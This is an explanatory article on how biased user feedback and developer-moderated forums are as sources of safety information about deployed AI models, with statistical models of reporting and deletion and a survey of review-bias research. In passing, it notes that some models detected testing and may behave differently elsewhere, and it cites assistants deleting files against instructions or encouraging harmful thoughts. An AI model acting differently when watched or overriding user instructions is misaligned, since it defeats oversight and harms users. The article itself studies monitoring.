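# User forums moderated by AI developers as a source of safety information: how biased they are and how to correct them

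## How AI developers hear from users after release

Companies that build AI models keep learning about them after release, both from their own records and from users. Users press a rating button, write to customer support, or describe what went wrong on a forum, a chat server or an issue tracker (a public list of reported software faults). Often the company itself runs the forum, and its staff or the moderators it appoints can remove posts. The remaining posts are a source of safety information because a user may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice or deletes files against instructions.

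Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves, and what effects it has, after it is in use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveyed the practice in 2025. Its staff reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts and people from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings.

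The case for monitoring AI products after release starts from the limits of testing. Developers run most tests before release in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of things people do with a product. A model can also answer the same request differently on different occasions, so one good answer does not guarantee another. Some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently elsewhere. The usual benchmarks also do not measure the whole product, which combines the model with servers, filters and tools. Finally, tests can miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about nine times out of ten, but a product that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times a day.

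Participants at the NIST workshops were wary of user feedback. One predicted that users would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer. Rao and colleagues, citing Dai and colleagues, add that people do not report when doing so is too much trouble or when they do not know they can. Workshop participants also complained that operators often cannot tell who is using a system, such as whether users are children or doctors. These are practitioners' opinions, presented without measurements.

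### The channels and what each one records

The simplest channel is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside a chatbot's answer. When a ChatGPT user presses one, OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Few people press these buttons, at least in the one setting with good numbers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covered 372 users of a coding assistant, Cider Chat, over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns of conversation. Users rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, in about 2% of all conversations. The researchers also scored the mood of users' messages, and found extreme frustration in roughly 0.2% of turns and extreme delight in 0.03%. Software developers at work may behave differently from the general public, so the exact share of turns they rate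 may not hold for other users.

Some ratings come without context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks users how a session is going and sends the company only their score. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a separate follow-up question that asks permission to upload the transcript. Without that permission, the company can tell that a session went badly but not why.

Feedback commands give developers more information. A Claude Code user who types "/feedback" sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and can also open an issue in the tool's public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years. But the command is off by default for anyone who uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's main cloud platform, so many business users will rarely appear in these reports. OpenAI has a similar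 gap in its playground, a web page where programmers try out models. Feedback sharing is off there until the account owner turns it on, which gives members of the organisation a thumbs-down button.

Support tickets are exchanges between a customer and the company that outsiders cannot read. They record a problem in the customer's words, usually with account details attached. They probably lean towards billing and login trouble, since OpenAI's *Guidelines* for its developer forum direct those questions to the help centre.

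A developer-run community is a forum, chat server or issue tracker where the company that makes the AI product, or people it appoints, can remove, hide or lock posts. For example, staff and community members run OpenAI's forum together, and the company reserves the right to remove content "at will and without notice". In practice, moderation is less arbitrary than that wording suggests. In a thread titled *A moderator just decided to hide a sum of my recent posts*, replies to the member who complained explain that anyone can flag a post and that moderators, who are long-standing members of the forum, then review the flag. One reply adds that the moderators had become stricter because ChatGPT users had come to far outnumber the programmers the forum is meant for.

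Under a post titled *Why is OpenAI Community quietly unlisting legitimate technical feedback?*, an automated reply tells the author that the post looks off-topic, that the ChatGPT team does not monitor the forum, and that ChatGPT discussion belongs on the company's Discord server. A detailed safety report about a ChatGPT fault could therefore be publicly visible on an official OpenAI site without reaching anyone able to fix it.

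Only people with administrator or owner rights can permanently delete an issue from a GitHub issue tracker, and GitHub's *Deleting an issue* notes that collaborators are not notified. The old link then leads to a "not found" message, but a query through GitHub's programming interface still shows that the issue was deleted. An outsider who kept a list of issue numbers could in principle check which ones had been deleted. A post removed from an ordinary forum may leave no such trace.

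Independent communities are forums about an AI product whose moderators do not answer to its developer. The developer's staff can read and reply to threads but cannot remove damaging ones. This makes these communities a useful comparison for developer-moderated forums, though their moderators have their own rules and loyalties.

Usage logs are the developer's own records of conversations or sessions, whether or not the user gave feedback. They are the closest to a complete source because nobody has to decide to report anything, but they also have gaps. By default, Anthropic does not receive operational metrics, such as delays and usage patterns, from most Claude Code sessions that run through outside cloud platforms. After 30 days, it deletes the conversations of consumers who decline to have them used for training, and some corporate customers have arranged for it to keep nothing.

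Deletion on that schedule can lead researchers back to volunteered feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with Claude may disempower users, needed many months of data to look for trends. Ordinary conversations had expired, so the study used conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The paper warns that people who rate conversations are a self-selected group, likely to pick notably good or bad ones, and that frequencies measured in this sample should not be compared with those from general traffic. The paper considers trends within the rated conversations informative, which is reasonable as long as the kinds of people who rate conversations, and the occasions on which they do so, stay roughly the same from month to month.

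The table shows who controls each channel. Its last column matters for turning a count of complaints into a rate, because a rate also requires the number of people who could have complained.

| Channel | Who can post | Who can delete | Is the number of users behind it known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings inside the product | Any user who sees the button | The developer | To the developer, yes; to outsiders, no |
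| Feedback commands | Users of the tool, unless an employer or cloud platform has the command switched off | The developer; site administrators for any public copy | To the developer, in part |
| Support tickets | Customers and other users who contact the company | The developer | To the developer, roughly |
| Developer-run communities | Anyone who registers and keeps to the rules | The developer's staff and the moderators it appoints | Membership, yes; how many product users ever visit, usually no |
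| Independent communities | Anyone the site admits | The community's moderators and the site's owner | No |
| Usage logs | Nobody; the software records sessions automatically | The developer, and in some products the user | To the developer, yes, for the traffic it records |

### What European rules require

In the European Union, listening to users is now part of how the largest AI developers show that they obey the law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate means of showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and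 OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers monitoring. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Measure 3.5 of the chapter commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring", the Code's term for post-deployment monitoring (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition). They must gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and take into account eleven example methods. These include collecting feedback from end users, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and rewards for finding bugs. They also include monitoring public forums and social media, though "for patterns of use", a phrase that fits misuse by customers better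 than faults in the model. Because signatories only have to take the methods into account, a company could consider forum monitoring, prefer other methods and still comply.

Measure 9.1 relates more closely to complaints. For serious incidents, signatories must review outside sources such as media reports and social media posts. They must also make it easier for users to report incidents to the company or to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

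The Code has no specific rule on the quality of this feedback. It requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again), but the glossary defines this standard of rigour for model evaluations alone. Signatories do not have to find out who sends user feedback, estimate how many affected users stay silent, or disclose that they moderate the forum they are monitoring. Yet Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability of harm, using information that includes whatever their monitoring has found. Two general provisions might fill the gap. The methods of estimation must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for the limitations of the assessment. A regulator could read into these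 provisions a duty to correct for biased feedback, but the text does not settle whether that reading is correct.

The question has had legal weight since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The European Commission had already announced in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for companies that signed the Code, enforcement would focus on whether they adhere to it. Adherence is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The AI Office has also opened its own complaint tool, described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). No developer can moderate it, but it takes allegations that a provider has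 broken the law, and few people with a misbehaving chatbot will think of making one.

### Finding a fault and measuring it

User reports can help with detection, which means finding out that a fault exists, and estimation, which means finding out how common it is. Suppose a town has a telephone line for potholes. One call is enough to send a crew to check, whether or not the caller is typical of the town. Now suppose the council also uses the calls to divide its repair budget. If the northern district has made forty calls and the southern district four, the north doesn't necessarily have ten times as many potholes. People in the south may not know the number, or may have given up on the council years ago. The clerk who keeps the log may also remove calls that seem rude or repetitive, and may remove more of the south's calls as a result. To estimate how common potholes are in each district,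 the council needs to know how many holes nobody reported and how many calls were removed from the log.

Forum posts leave out some users' experiences because people choose whether to post, and those who post differ from those who do not. The direction of this self-selection bias is hard to predict, because anger gives people a reason to write but enthusiasts are more likely to have joined the forum.

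Entries are missing from the log because of moderation, which covers any decision by someone other than the author to remove, hide, lock or move a post. Most moderation rules have nothing to do with protecting a company's image. The OpenAI guidelines forbid insults, spam and sharing personal information. They also ask members to search before starting a new thread and not to post the same thing in several places. These rules are sensible for a help forum, and they also help with detecting faults, since one clear thread is easier to act on than fifty scattered ones. But they make it much harder to estimate how many people a fault affects. If people who encounter a fault find an existing thread and post nothing, the number of threads is almost no guide to the number of people affected.

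One surviving post can reveal a fault, but an absence of posts proves little, because everyone who encountered the fault may have moved on without reporting it, or a moderator may have removed the only report. Moderators of a developer-run forum ultimately answer to the company whose product is at fault. That company has a commercial interest in how the forum looks to prospective customers, but it also has an interest in hearing about faults early. How far can a developer trust posts on a forum it moderates to reveal faults, and to measure how often they occur?

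## How a fault becomes a visible forum post: a simple model

Six things have to happen before a forum post can help a developer fix a fault. The fault has to occur, and a user has to notice it, decide to write about it, and choose this forum over Reddit or a message to a friend. The moderators then have to leave the post up, and an employee who can act on it has to read it.

Suppose that a coding assistant deletes files that 1,000 users had told it to keep. Of these users, 600 notice, 30 write about it somewhere, and 12 post about it on the developer's forum. Moderators leave up 10 of the 12 posts, and someone on the right team reads 5. These numbers are invented to show how the losses multiply. The reporting rate, meaning the share of people with a given experience who post about it in a given channel, is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%. The survival rate, meaning the share of posts of a given kind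 that remain visible after moderation, is 10 in 12.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A harm enters a database only if someone detects it, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and passes the record on, and the database's editors then pick it up and judge it to be in scope. They write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". If one fault gets through each of four stages half as often as another, it ends up with one-sixteenth as many reports. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker gets through easily, while most slow harm spread thinly over many people never reaches a database.

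Reading is also a filter, because nobody can read every post. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google, looked for AI harms in 5.7 million Reddit posts. The team excluded all comments and all posts under 50 words, then used a language model to select relevant posts from the rest. The model selected 575,000. The researchers checked 50 of the selected posts and found 15 false alarms. They also checked 50 rejected posts and found one missed report. The model rejected up to five million posts, so if the same rate held across all of them, it would have missed as many as 100,000 reports, though this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss.

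Research on shop and hotel ratings offers a way to sort the reasons why an experience does or doesn't turn into a public complaint. Bondi and Rossi (2026), in *Online Reviews*, divide the making of a rating into six components, and each has a counterpart on an AI forum:

- Experienced quality covers what the customer actually received. On the forum, this is the fault itself.
- Expectations come from before the purchase. A user who expects chatbots to invent references may shrug when one does.
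- Context covers the circumstances of the rating, such as the angry thread a user has just read.
- Strategic distortions include fake reviews. A moderator who removes a post to protect the product would belong here as well.
- Tastes differ between people, and some enjoy flattery that leads them into bad decisions.
- Selection into reviewing is the decision to write at all.

Separating the components helps in choosing remedies, because a measure aimed at one may not change the others. For example, an easier reporting form will bring in more posts from people who know that something went wrong, but not from people who liked the flattery. Bondi and Rossi also warn that many distortions are hard to reduce without creating new trade-offs.

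A forum's owner can influence both what users post and what readers see. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of review prompts, separates a platform's control over who is asked for a review, and when, from its control over how reviews become a displayed rating. It notes that research has concentrated on the asking. A developer that sends ChatGPT complaints to a different site changes what is posted, and one that removes or locks threads changes what readers see.

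### From the share of users to the share of posts

A developer wants to know what share of users a fault affects, but on the forum it can only measure the share of posts about the fault. A short formula connects the two. It is simplest when written in odds, which are the number of cases with the fault divided by the number without it. If a fault affects 2% of users, the odds are 2 to 98.

Suppose a product has N users and a share p of them meet the fault. Affected users post at rate r₁ and everyone else at rate r₀. Moderators leave up a share s₁ of the posts about the fault and s₀ of the other posts. The forum then shows N × p × r₁ × s₁ posts about the fault and N × (1 − p) × r₀ × s₀ posts about other things. Dividing one by the other gives:

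**odds among visible posts = p/(1 − p) × r₁/r₀ × s₁/s₀**

The visible odds equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of reporting rates and the ratio of survival rates. This formula assumes that each post is about one thing and that readers classify it correctly.

N no longer appears in the formula, so a forum with ten times as many members gives an equally wrong answer. Sterner (2026) makes the same point in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research on ratings. Random noise shrinks as reviews accumulate, but an error that pushes all ratings in one direction does not.

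If a fault affects 2% of users, and they post ten times as often as everyone else, the true odds are 0.0204. Multiplying them by the ratio of reporting rates, 10, gives 0.204, so 16.9% of posts concern the fault. If moderators then remove half of those posts and 5% of the rest, the ratio of survival rates is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. This lowers the odds to 0.107 and the fault's share of posts to 9.7%.

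Users post less about a harm that they do not notice or that they enjoy. If such a harm also affects 2% of users, but they post about it only a fifth as often as other users post about other things, 0.4% of posts concern the harm before moderation. If moderators treat these posts as they treated those about the noisy fault, the share drops to 0.2%. The counts below assume that there are 100,000 users and that 1% of unaffected users post.

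| Case (true share of users: 2%) | Posts about the fault | Other posts | Share about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fault, before moderation | 200 | 980 | 16.9% |
| Noisy fault, after moderation | 100 | 931 | 9.7% |
| Unnoticed or enjoyed harm, before moderation | 4 | 980 | 0.4% |
| Unnoticed or enjoyed harm, after moderation | 2 | 931 | 0.2% |

For the noisy fault, deleting a hundred reports has moved the share closer to the truth, but only because one bias happens to offset another. If the moderators had deleted 90% of the reports about the fault and nothing else, 20 of the remaining 1,000 posts would concern it, which is exactly the correct share of 2%. So a forum might be heavily censored even if its complaints match the true rate of a fault.

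Each lost report might have contained the prompt, the software version or another detail that would let an engineer reproduce the fault. Having fewer reports also makes the count less precise. A count of 200 typically varies by about 7% through chance alone, and a count of 100 by about 10%. Sterner describes this trade-off for rating systems in general, where a measure that reduces bias can increase random error by shrinking the sample. For example, strict checks on who may post a review keep out fake reviews but also deter some honest customers.

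Both ratios make the forum understate the unnoticed harm, by a factor of five before moderation and nine afterwards. A developer who saw two posts about it among 933 would have little reason to investigate, even though the problem affects 2,000 people.

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a user reports an experience depends on the quality being measured. In both examples, the fault itself changes how likely a user is to post. Moderation can add to the problem if it depends on what the post is about.

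### The chance of hearing about a fault at all

Detecting a fault requires a different calculation, because one post can be enough. Suppose a fault harms 100 people and each has a 1% chance of posting. The chance that nobody posts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one post is 63%. If moderators delete half of such posts, each person's chance of producing a visible one falls to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one appears falls to 39%.

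Without deletion, the fault would have to harm about 300 people before the developer had a 95% chance of seeing a post about it. If half the posts were deleted, it would have to harm about 600. The difference hardly matters for a cosmetic fault, but if the fault is dangerous medical advice, about 300 more people are harmed before the developer has the same chance of seeing a post.

The calculation assumes that users post independently of one another and that moderators decide at random whether to remove each post. Real moderators follow rules, so they are likely to treat similar posts alike. Suppose instead that they remove everything on half of all topics and nothing on the other half. The chance of at least one visible post is then 32% when 100 people are harmed. With 1,000 people harmed, it reaches 50% and can go no higher, because a rule that removes a whole topic can hide a fault however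 many people it harms. Under random removal, the chance with 1,000 people harmed would exceed 99%.

Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. If moderators keep one thread on each fault and delete the repeats, the chance of detection remains 63%, but the count never exceeds one, no matter how many people the fault has harmed.

Harms that people don't recognise are also unlikely to show up on a forum. At a reporting rate of 0.2%, there is an 18% chance that a hundred injured users produce at least one post, and about a 10% chance that a post stays visible if moderators delete half. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms are too diffuse, private or personal for incident reports to capture. For those harms, they recommend surveys of how common the harm is and data from the companies that provide the systems.

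How soon a developer hears about a fault also depends on when the people affected choose to speak, as Rowe and colleagues point out. They could see new complaints in their data within days of a product change, much sooner than databases that wait for news coverage. But someone who takes six months to realise that a chatbot has been encouraging a delusion won't post about it before then, if they post at all.

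### What a count of posts leaves open

Suppose that 50 posts about a fault appear in one month. If no posts were deleted, they could come from 5,000 affected users with a reporting rate of 1%, or from 500 with a rate of 10%. If half the posts were deleted, the number of affected users doubles in both cases. The count is a product of several unknown numbers, so many combinations give 50.

Shares have the same weakness. If an analyst sees that 9.7% of posts concern a fault, the formula can be used to estimate how many users the fault affects, but even if the analyst also knew how many posts the moderators removed, the estimate would depend on how often affected users post. It is 1% of users if they post 20 times as often as others, 9% if they post twice as often, and half of all users if they post a fifth as often. The analyst can't tell from the visible posts which estimate is right.

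City governments face the same difficulty with calls about fallen trees and broken roads. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, call it the benchmark problem. They prove that, in their model, an analyst who discards repeat reports of the same incident cannot distinguish a low rate of incidents from a low reporting rate. Repeat reports let them estimate the reporting rate, because the first call establishes that the tree is down and the later calls show how readily people phone about it. If a fallen tree draws five more calls in the ten days after the first, residents are calling about once every two days, so the first call probably came about two days after the tree fell. Using more than 100,000 reports from New York, they found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable incidents at about three times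 the rate of residents of Queens.

A forum that asks members to search before starting a thread, as OpenAI's does, loses this information. Repeats on a forum would also be harder to interpret than calls about a tree, because later posters have usually read the earlier posts. One vivid thread can persuade many readers, some of them correctly, that they have the same problem. Sterner warns that more reviews do not remove this kind of influence, since each new review partly repeats earlier ones.

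Ratings can be informative when more of the chain is known. *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2022) models how eBay buyers decide whether to leave a rating and fits the model to the site's data. In the simulations, a seller's record revealed the seller's type after about 100 transactions, which produced 65 to 70 ratings, or roughly two for every three transactions. eBay also has a record of every transaction. An AI forum has neither such a high reporting rate nor a record of every user affected by a fault. At a reporting rate of 1%, a hundred affected users would produce one post.

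Changes over time are sometimes safer to interpret than levels. If the reporting rate and the survival rate stay the same from one month to the next, they cancel when the analyst divides one month's count by the other's. Suppose posts about a fault rise from 40 to 80 while the number of users grows by 60%. The analyst can then work out that the fault has become 25% more common per user without knowing either rate.

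Mengesha and colleagues build their method on this cancellation, and their main example shows why it must account for the number of users. They wanted to know how many times US users had sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot had encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. One public incident database held two matching cases for 2024. For 2025, its entries implied between about 10,000 and 110,000, mostly because two of them summarised large numbers of conversations. The researchers instead used usage figures, OpenAI's own statistics and several simplifying assumptions to estimate that there were 2.4 million such responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The number of bad responses therefore grew, while the share of these conversations that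 contained one fell from 60% to about a third. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, their model gave this pattern a probability of only 59% and assigned most of the remainder to "unclassifiable".

The cancellation fails when posting habits or moderation change. If a fault becomes twice as common in the same month that moderators begin deleting half the posts about it, the number of visible posts stays the same. This could realistically happen on OpenAI's forum, where by one member's account the moderators became stricter as ChatGPT users came to outnumber programmers. Even when the product hasn't changed, news coverage can raise the count by prompting more people to post, and a new Discord channel can lower it by drawing posts away from the forum.

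About 8,500 posts in Rowe and colleagues' data express grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it permanently retired GPT-4o after briefly bringing it back. The timing is strong evidence that the changes distressed some users. The height of the peaks is weaker evidence of how many, because an announcement that reaches everyone on the same day also gives everyone an occasion to post. More than half of the posts came from three Reddit communities.

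A trend is therefore most trustworthy when it comes from one channel with unchanged rules and a similar mix of users, during a period with little publicity. It should also be large compared with any plausible drift in the two rates. If the reporting rate could easily have risen by half, a 30% rise in posts is no reason to think the fault has spread.

### Why an owner would hide bad news, and whom it hurts

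Hauser (2023), in *Censorship and Reputation*, studies when a firm gains by suppressing complaints. In the model, a firm can spend money on improving its product or on hiding bad news about it. Bad news arises only while the product is poor. Customers cannot see the product's quality, so they judge it by the news that gets through.

The firm will invest in quality only if hiding bad news is expensive enough. A good product saves the firm from bad news, but the firm could also pay to hide that news, so good quality is never worth more to the firm than the hiding costs it would avoid. If hiding costs k and investing in quality costs c, both per unit of time, the firm will invest only if k is at least c × (1 + r/λ). Here r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, and λ is how often its quality has a chance to change. For a patient firm (one with a low r), hiding must cost roughly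 at least as much as investing in quality.

When hiding is cheaper than that, the firm never invests, customers expect this, and its reputation collapses. When hiding is moderately expensive, quality can stay high in the long run, and the firm can be better off than if hiding were impossible. If it can't hide bad news, an unlucky young firm can get such a bad reputation that improving its product is no longer profitable. Hauser suggests that regulators and platforms may do well to make hiding bad news costly, but that making it impossible could hurt new firms.

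Deleting a forum post takes a moderator seconds, while fixing a fault in a language model may take months. By Hauser's reasoning, it is dangerous when hiding a fault is this much easier than fixing it. In practice, a developer cannot hide much by deleting posts from its own forum, because users can complain in independent communities. Those communities give the developer less reason to hide bad news, which helps even people who never read them.

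A developer with a good product may also delete complaints, so deletion alone doesn't show that a product is bad. In the model in *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020), firms always put some effort into biasing their reviews, whether their products are good or bad. Customers even benefit when the firm with the better product tries harder, because its efforts steer them towards that product.

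Sun (2024), in *A dynamic model of censorship*, reaches a similarly mixed result. In the model, an evaluator decides whether to keep or dismiss someone who can spend resources to hide bad news. If only incompetent people generate bad news, hiding it hurts both the evaluator and competent people, who cannot prove that they have hidden nothing. If competent people sometimes generate bad news too, hiding it can help everyone. Competent people gain more from staying, so they keep hiding bad news at a point where incompetent people have given up, and any bad news that still gets out then points to incompetence.

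Many complaints about AI models are inconclusive in this way, since the user's instructions or some other software may have caused the problem. Even so, the benefit Sun describes is unlikely to carry over to safety reports. Sun's evaluator only has to make one yes-or-no decision, whereas an engineer looking for a fault needs the details in the complaint. Deleting the complaint removes those details, whatever the motive.

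The theory also assumes that those being judged learn nothing from bad news, because the firm in Hauser's model always knows how good its product is and the person under evaluation in Sun's knows how competent they are. A shop that deletes a review about a broken kettle probably knows about its kettles already, so it misleads its customers rather than itself. But an AI developer reads the forum because it often doesn't know what its model is doing to users, so deleting a report may destroy information it needs.

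The company could avoid that loss by having moderators send the safety team a copy of every post they hide from the public. The survival rate for the team would then be 100%, and its chance of detecting the fault that harmed 100 people would be 63%, compared with 39% for outsiders. The company would also know what it had removed, so it could calculate the ratio of survival rates. It still would not know the ratio of reporting rates, because the archive would contain only what people wrote.

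Whether such a copy helps depends on who sees it and when. A post full of insults breaks the forum's rules even if it contains the only clear description of a dangerous fault. If a moderator deletes it before anyone on the safety team has seen it, the warning is lost in practice, even if a copy remains in a database that nobody searches. People within a company also have different interests. One of Sun's examples is a division manager who doctors the reports that reach the chief executive. Staff responsible for a product's public image or launch date may welcome the deletion of a thread that the safety team would have wanted to read.

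Deletion can also teach users to stop posting, and an archive can't recover posts that were never written. Suppose people who have seen posts vanish become half as likely to write one, so the reporting rate drops from 1% to 0.5%. A company that keeps every post would then have a 39% chance of hearing about the fault that harmed 100 people. If it also loses half of the posts it receives, the chance is 22%. Deletion will probably most discourage people who write about whatever the moderators tend to remove. That would lower the reporting rate for those faults more than for others and change the ratio that nobody can observe.

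Regulators, journalists, independent researchers and prospective customers see only the posts that remain on the forum, so a private archive doesn't help them. They can, however, adjust how they interpret a lack of posts about a fault. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a fault has harmed 100 people and that there is no fault. If moderators delete nothing and no post about the fault has appeared, the probability of the fault drops from 50% to 27%. If the outsider knows that moderators delete half of such posts, it drops only to 38%. This suspicion also harms careful developers with nothing to hide, because outsiders can't tell a forum where nobody reported a fault from one where moderators deleted the reports.

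Other users are outsiders too. Someone whose coding assistant has just deleted a folder may search the forum for similar cases. If the moderators have removed those posts, that person may conclude that the mistake was their own and never report it.

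## Who writes reviews: evidence from rating data and experiments

The visible posts on a forum don't show how much more likely people are to write about a terrible experience than an ordinary one. Researchers who study shops, restaurants and hotels have come closer to measuring this, because they sometimes know what customers thought whether or not they wrote a review. The studies covered books, songs and hotel rooms rather than AI products, but they give an idea of which biases to expect on a forum and how large they can get.

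### The J-shaped distribution

On many shopping sites, most ratings are at the top of the scale, some are at the bottom and few lie between. This pattern is called a J-shaped distribution because it looks roughly like the letter on a bar chart. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, found it in about 4.25 million Amazon ratings of books, DVDs and videos, collected in 2005. Between 72% and 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. Among individual products with at least 20 reviews, about 90% had ratings with more than one peak. Even products that averaged three stars had many high and low ratings but few in the middle.

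The J shape could reflect what customers think, or it could arise because reviewers exaggerate or because people with middling opinions don't write reviews. To choose between these explanations, Hu and colleagues gave 66 students a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, and asked all of them to rate it on a website that resembled Amazon's, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had chosen to post. Sixty students rated it, and their ratings had a single peak in the middle of the scale. Five-star ratings made up 3% of the total and one-star ratings 7%. On Amazon, nearly half of the ratings for the same CD were five stars and 17% were one star. The average was also higher on Amazon, at 3.54 stars compared with 3.12.

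Hu and colleagues concluded that two biases produce the J-shaped distribution of ratings. Purchasing bias raises the average because people who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so they never give it a low rating. Under-reporting bias reduces the share of moderate ratings because people with moderate experiences post reviews less often than people with extreme ones. The students gave some direct support for the second bias, since those who felt more strongly about the CD also said they would be more willing to review it on Amazon.

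A mathematical model in the same paper shows how the two biases combine. Opinions of a product follow a bell curve centred on its true quality. People whose opinion would fall below the price do not buy it, and buyers write a review only if their opinion is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Let a be the price, b the lower threshold and c the upper threshold, all measured in standard deviations from the true quality. The average review then equals the true quality only if

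**φ(c) = φ(b) − φ(a)**

where φ is the height of the bell curve at each point. Suppose that people write when their opinion is more than one standard deviation from the centre, and that those who would be more than 1.5 below it never buy. Out of 1,000 people, 67 do not buy, 92 buy and complain, and 159 buy and praise. Opinions among the 1,000 are perfectly balanced, yet 63% of the reviews are positive and the average review is half a standard deviation too high. If everyone bought the product, praise and complaints would balance and the average would be correct, even though nobody in the middle had written anything.

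One CD and sixty students are too little evidence for a general rule. Only about two students gave the CD five stars, and about four gave it one star. The comparison with Amazon also can't separate the bias in who buys from the bias in who reviews, because the students had neither bought the CD nor volunteered to review it. Separating the two would require ratings from everyone in a group of buyers, a test Hu and colleagues suggest for future research. The students may also have been lukewarm because they had no reason to care about a CD that someone had handed them. If the buyers included many devoted fans, their opinions could have been more extreme than the students' even if every buyer had posted a review.

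In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) asked 307 master's students to review a restaurant or a book. They randomly assigned some students to review the last one they had visited or read, and others to choose one that they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. All the students had chosen to visit the restaurant or read the book, so purchasing bias was the same in both groups. Students who could choose what to review mostly gave extreme ratings, while the ratings of those who could not peaked at four stars. This is good evidence of under-reporting bias. The peak at four rather than three also fits purchasing bias, since people mostly go to restaurants they expect to like.

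A 2017 paper by the researchers who ran the CD experiment found that shoppers know about both biases and look beyond the average rating to allow for them, but only partly succeed. Sellers can adjust their prices in response, and the biases may leave both sellers and customers worse off.

### People who review often

Schoenmueller and colleagues also checked how common the J shape is, using more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured polarity, the share of ratings at the two ends of the scale, such as one and five stars on a five-star scale. If people used all five ratings equally often, polarity would be 40%, so the researchers counted anything higher as polarised. More than two-thirds of the platforms were above 40%, including Amazon and Airbnb. But polarity was below 30% on RateBeer, a site for beer drinkers, and on Netflix and MovieLens, where people rate films.

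The average number of reviews per reviewer alone accounted for 39% of the variation in polarity between platforms. Someone who has posted only once probably had an unusual reason to, unlike someone who reviews nearly everything they buy and so has little room to be selective. The 39% figure is a rough estimate because the comparison covered only 22 platforms, which also differed in other ways, such as the length of their rating scales.

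Yelp allowed a cleaner comparison, between people who had reviewed the same restaurants. The least frequent quarter of reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, compared with 36% for the most frequent quarter. Frequent reviewers might just eat out more, so the researchers surveyed 95 Yelp reviewers about how often they went to restaurants. Those who posted more reviews had reviewed a larger share of the restaurants they visited. Frequent reviewers were not harsher than others, and gave the higher proportion of positive ratings in 63% of the restaurants where the two groups differed.

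Selective reviewing makes an average rating less useful. For 39 popular songs, Schoenmueller and colleagues compared Amazon's ratings with those of 146 people in an online survey, who rated every song they knew from a list. The survey average explained 17% of the variation in the songs' sales rank on Amazon, while Amazon's average explained 0.4%. They also found that, across 150 films, the correlation between critics' and users' ratings was 0.79 on IMDb, where the average reviewer had written 367 reviews, but only 0.37 on Amazon, where the average reviewer had written four. The two sites attract different people, so selectivity may not explain the whole gap.

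In the song data, the number of reviews predicted sales better than Amazon's average rating did. In its summary of the research, Columbia Business School therefore advises shoppers to pay more attention to the number of reviews than to the ratings. It also reports the researchers' suggestion that platforms give more weight to frequent reviewers.

Frequent and occasional posters also differ in their motives. In *To post or not to post*, Möller-Herm, Gottschalk and Mafael (2025) ran seven experiments on how people decide whether to post when earlier reviewers disagree with them. Frequent posters preferred to post when they were in the minority, which let them show who they were as reviewers. Occasional posters saw a social risk in doing so and were reluctant to post, perhaps even when anonymous. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which people withheld minority opinions as much online as offline,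 and a study of a travel site whose members held back neutral and negative reviews because most existing ones were positive.

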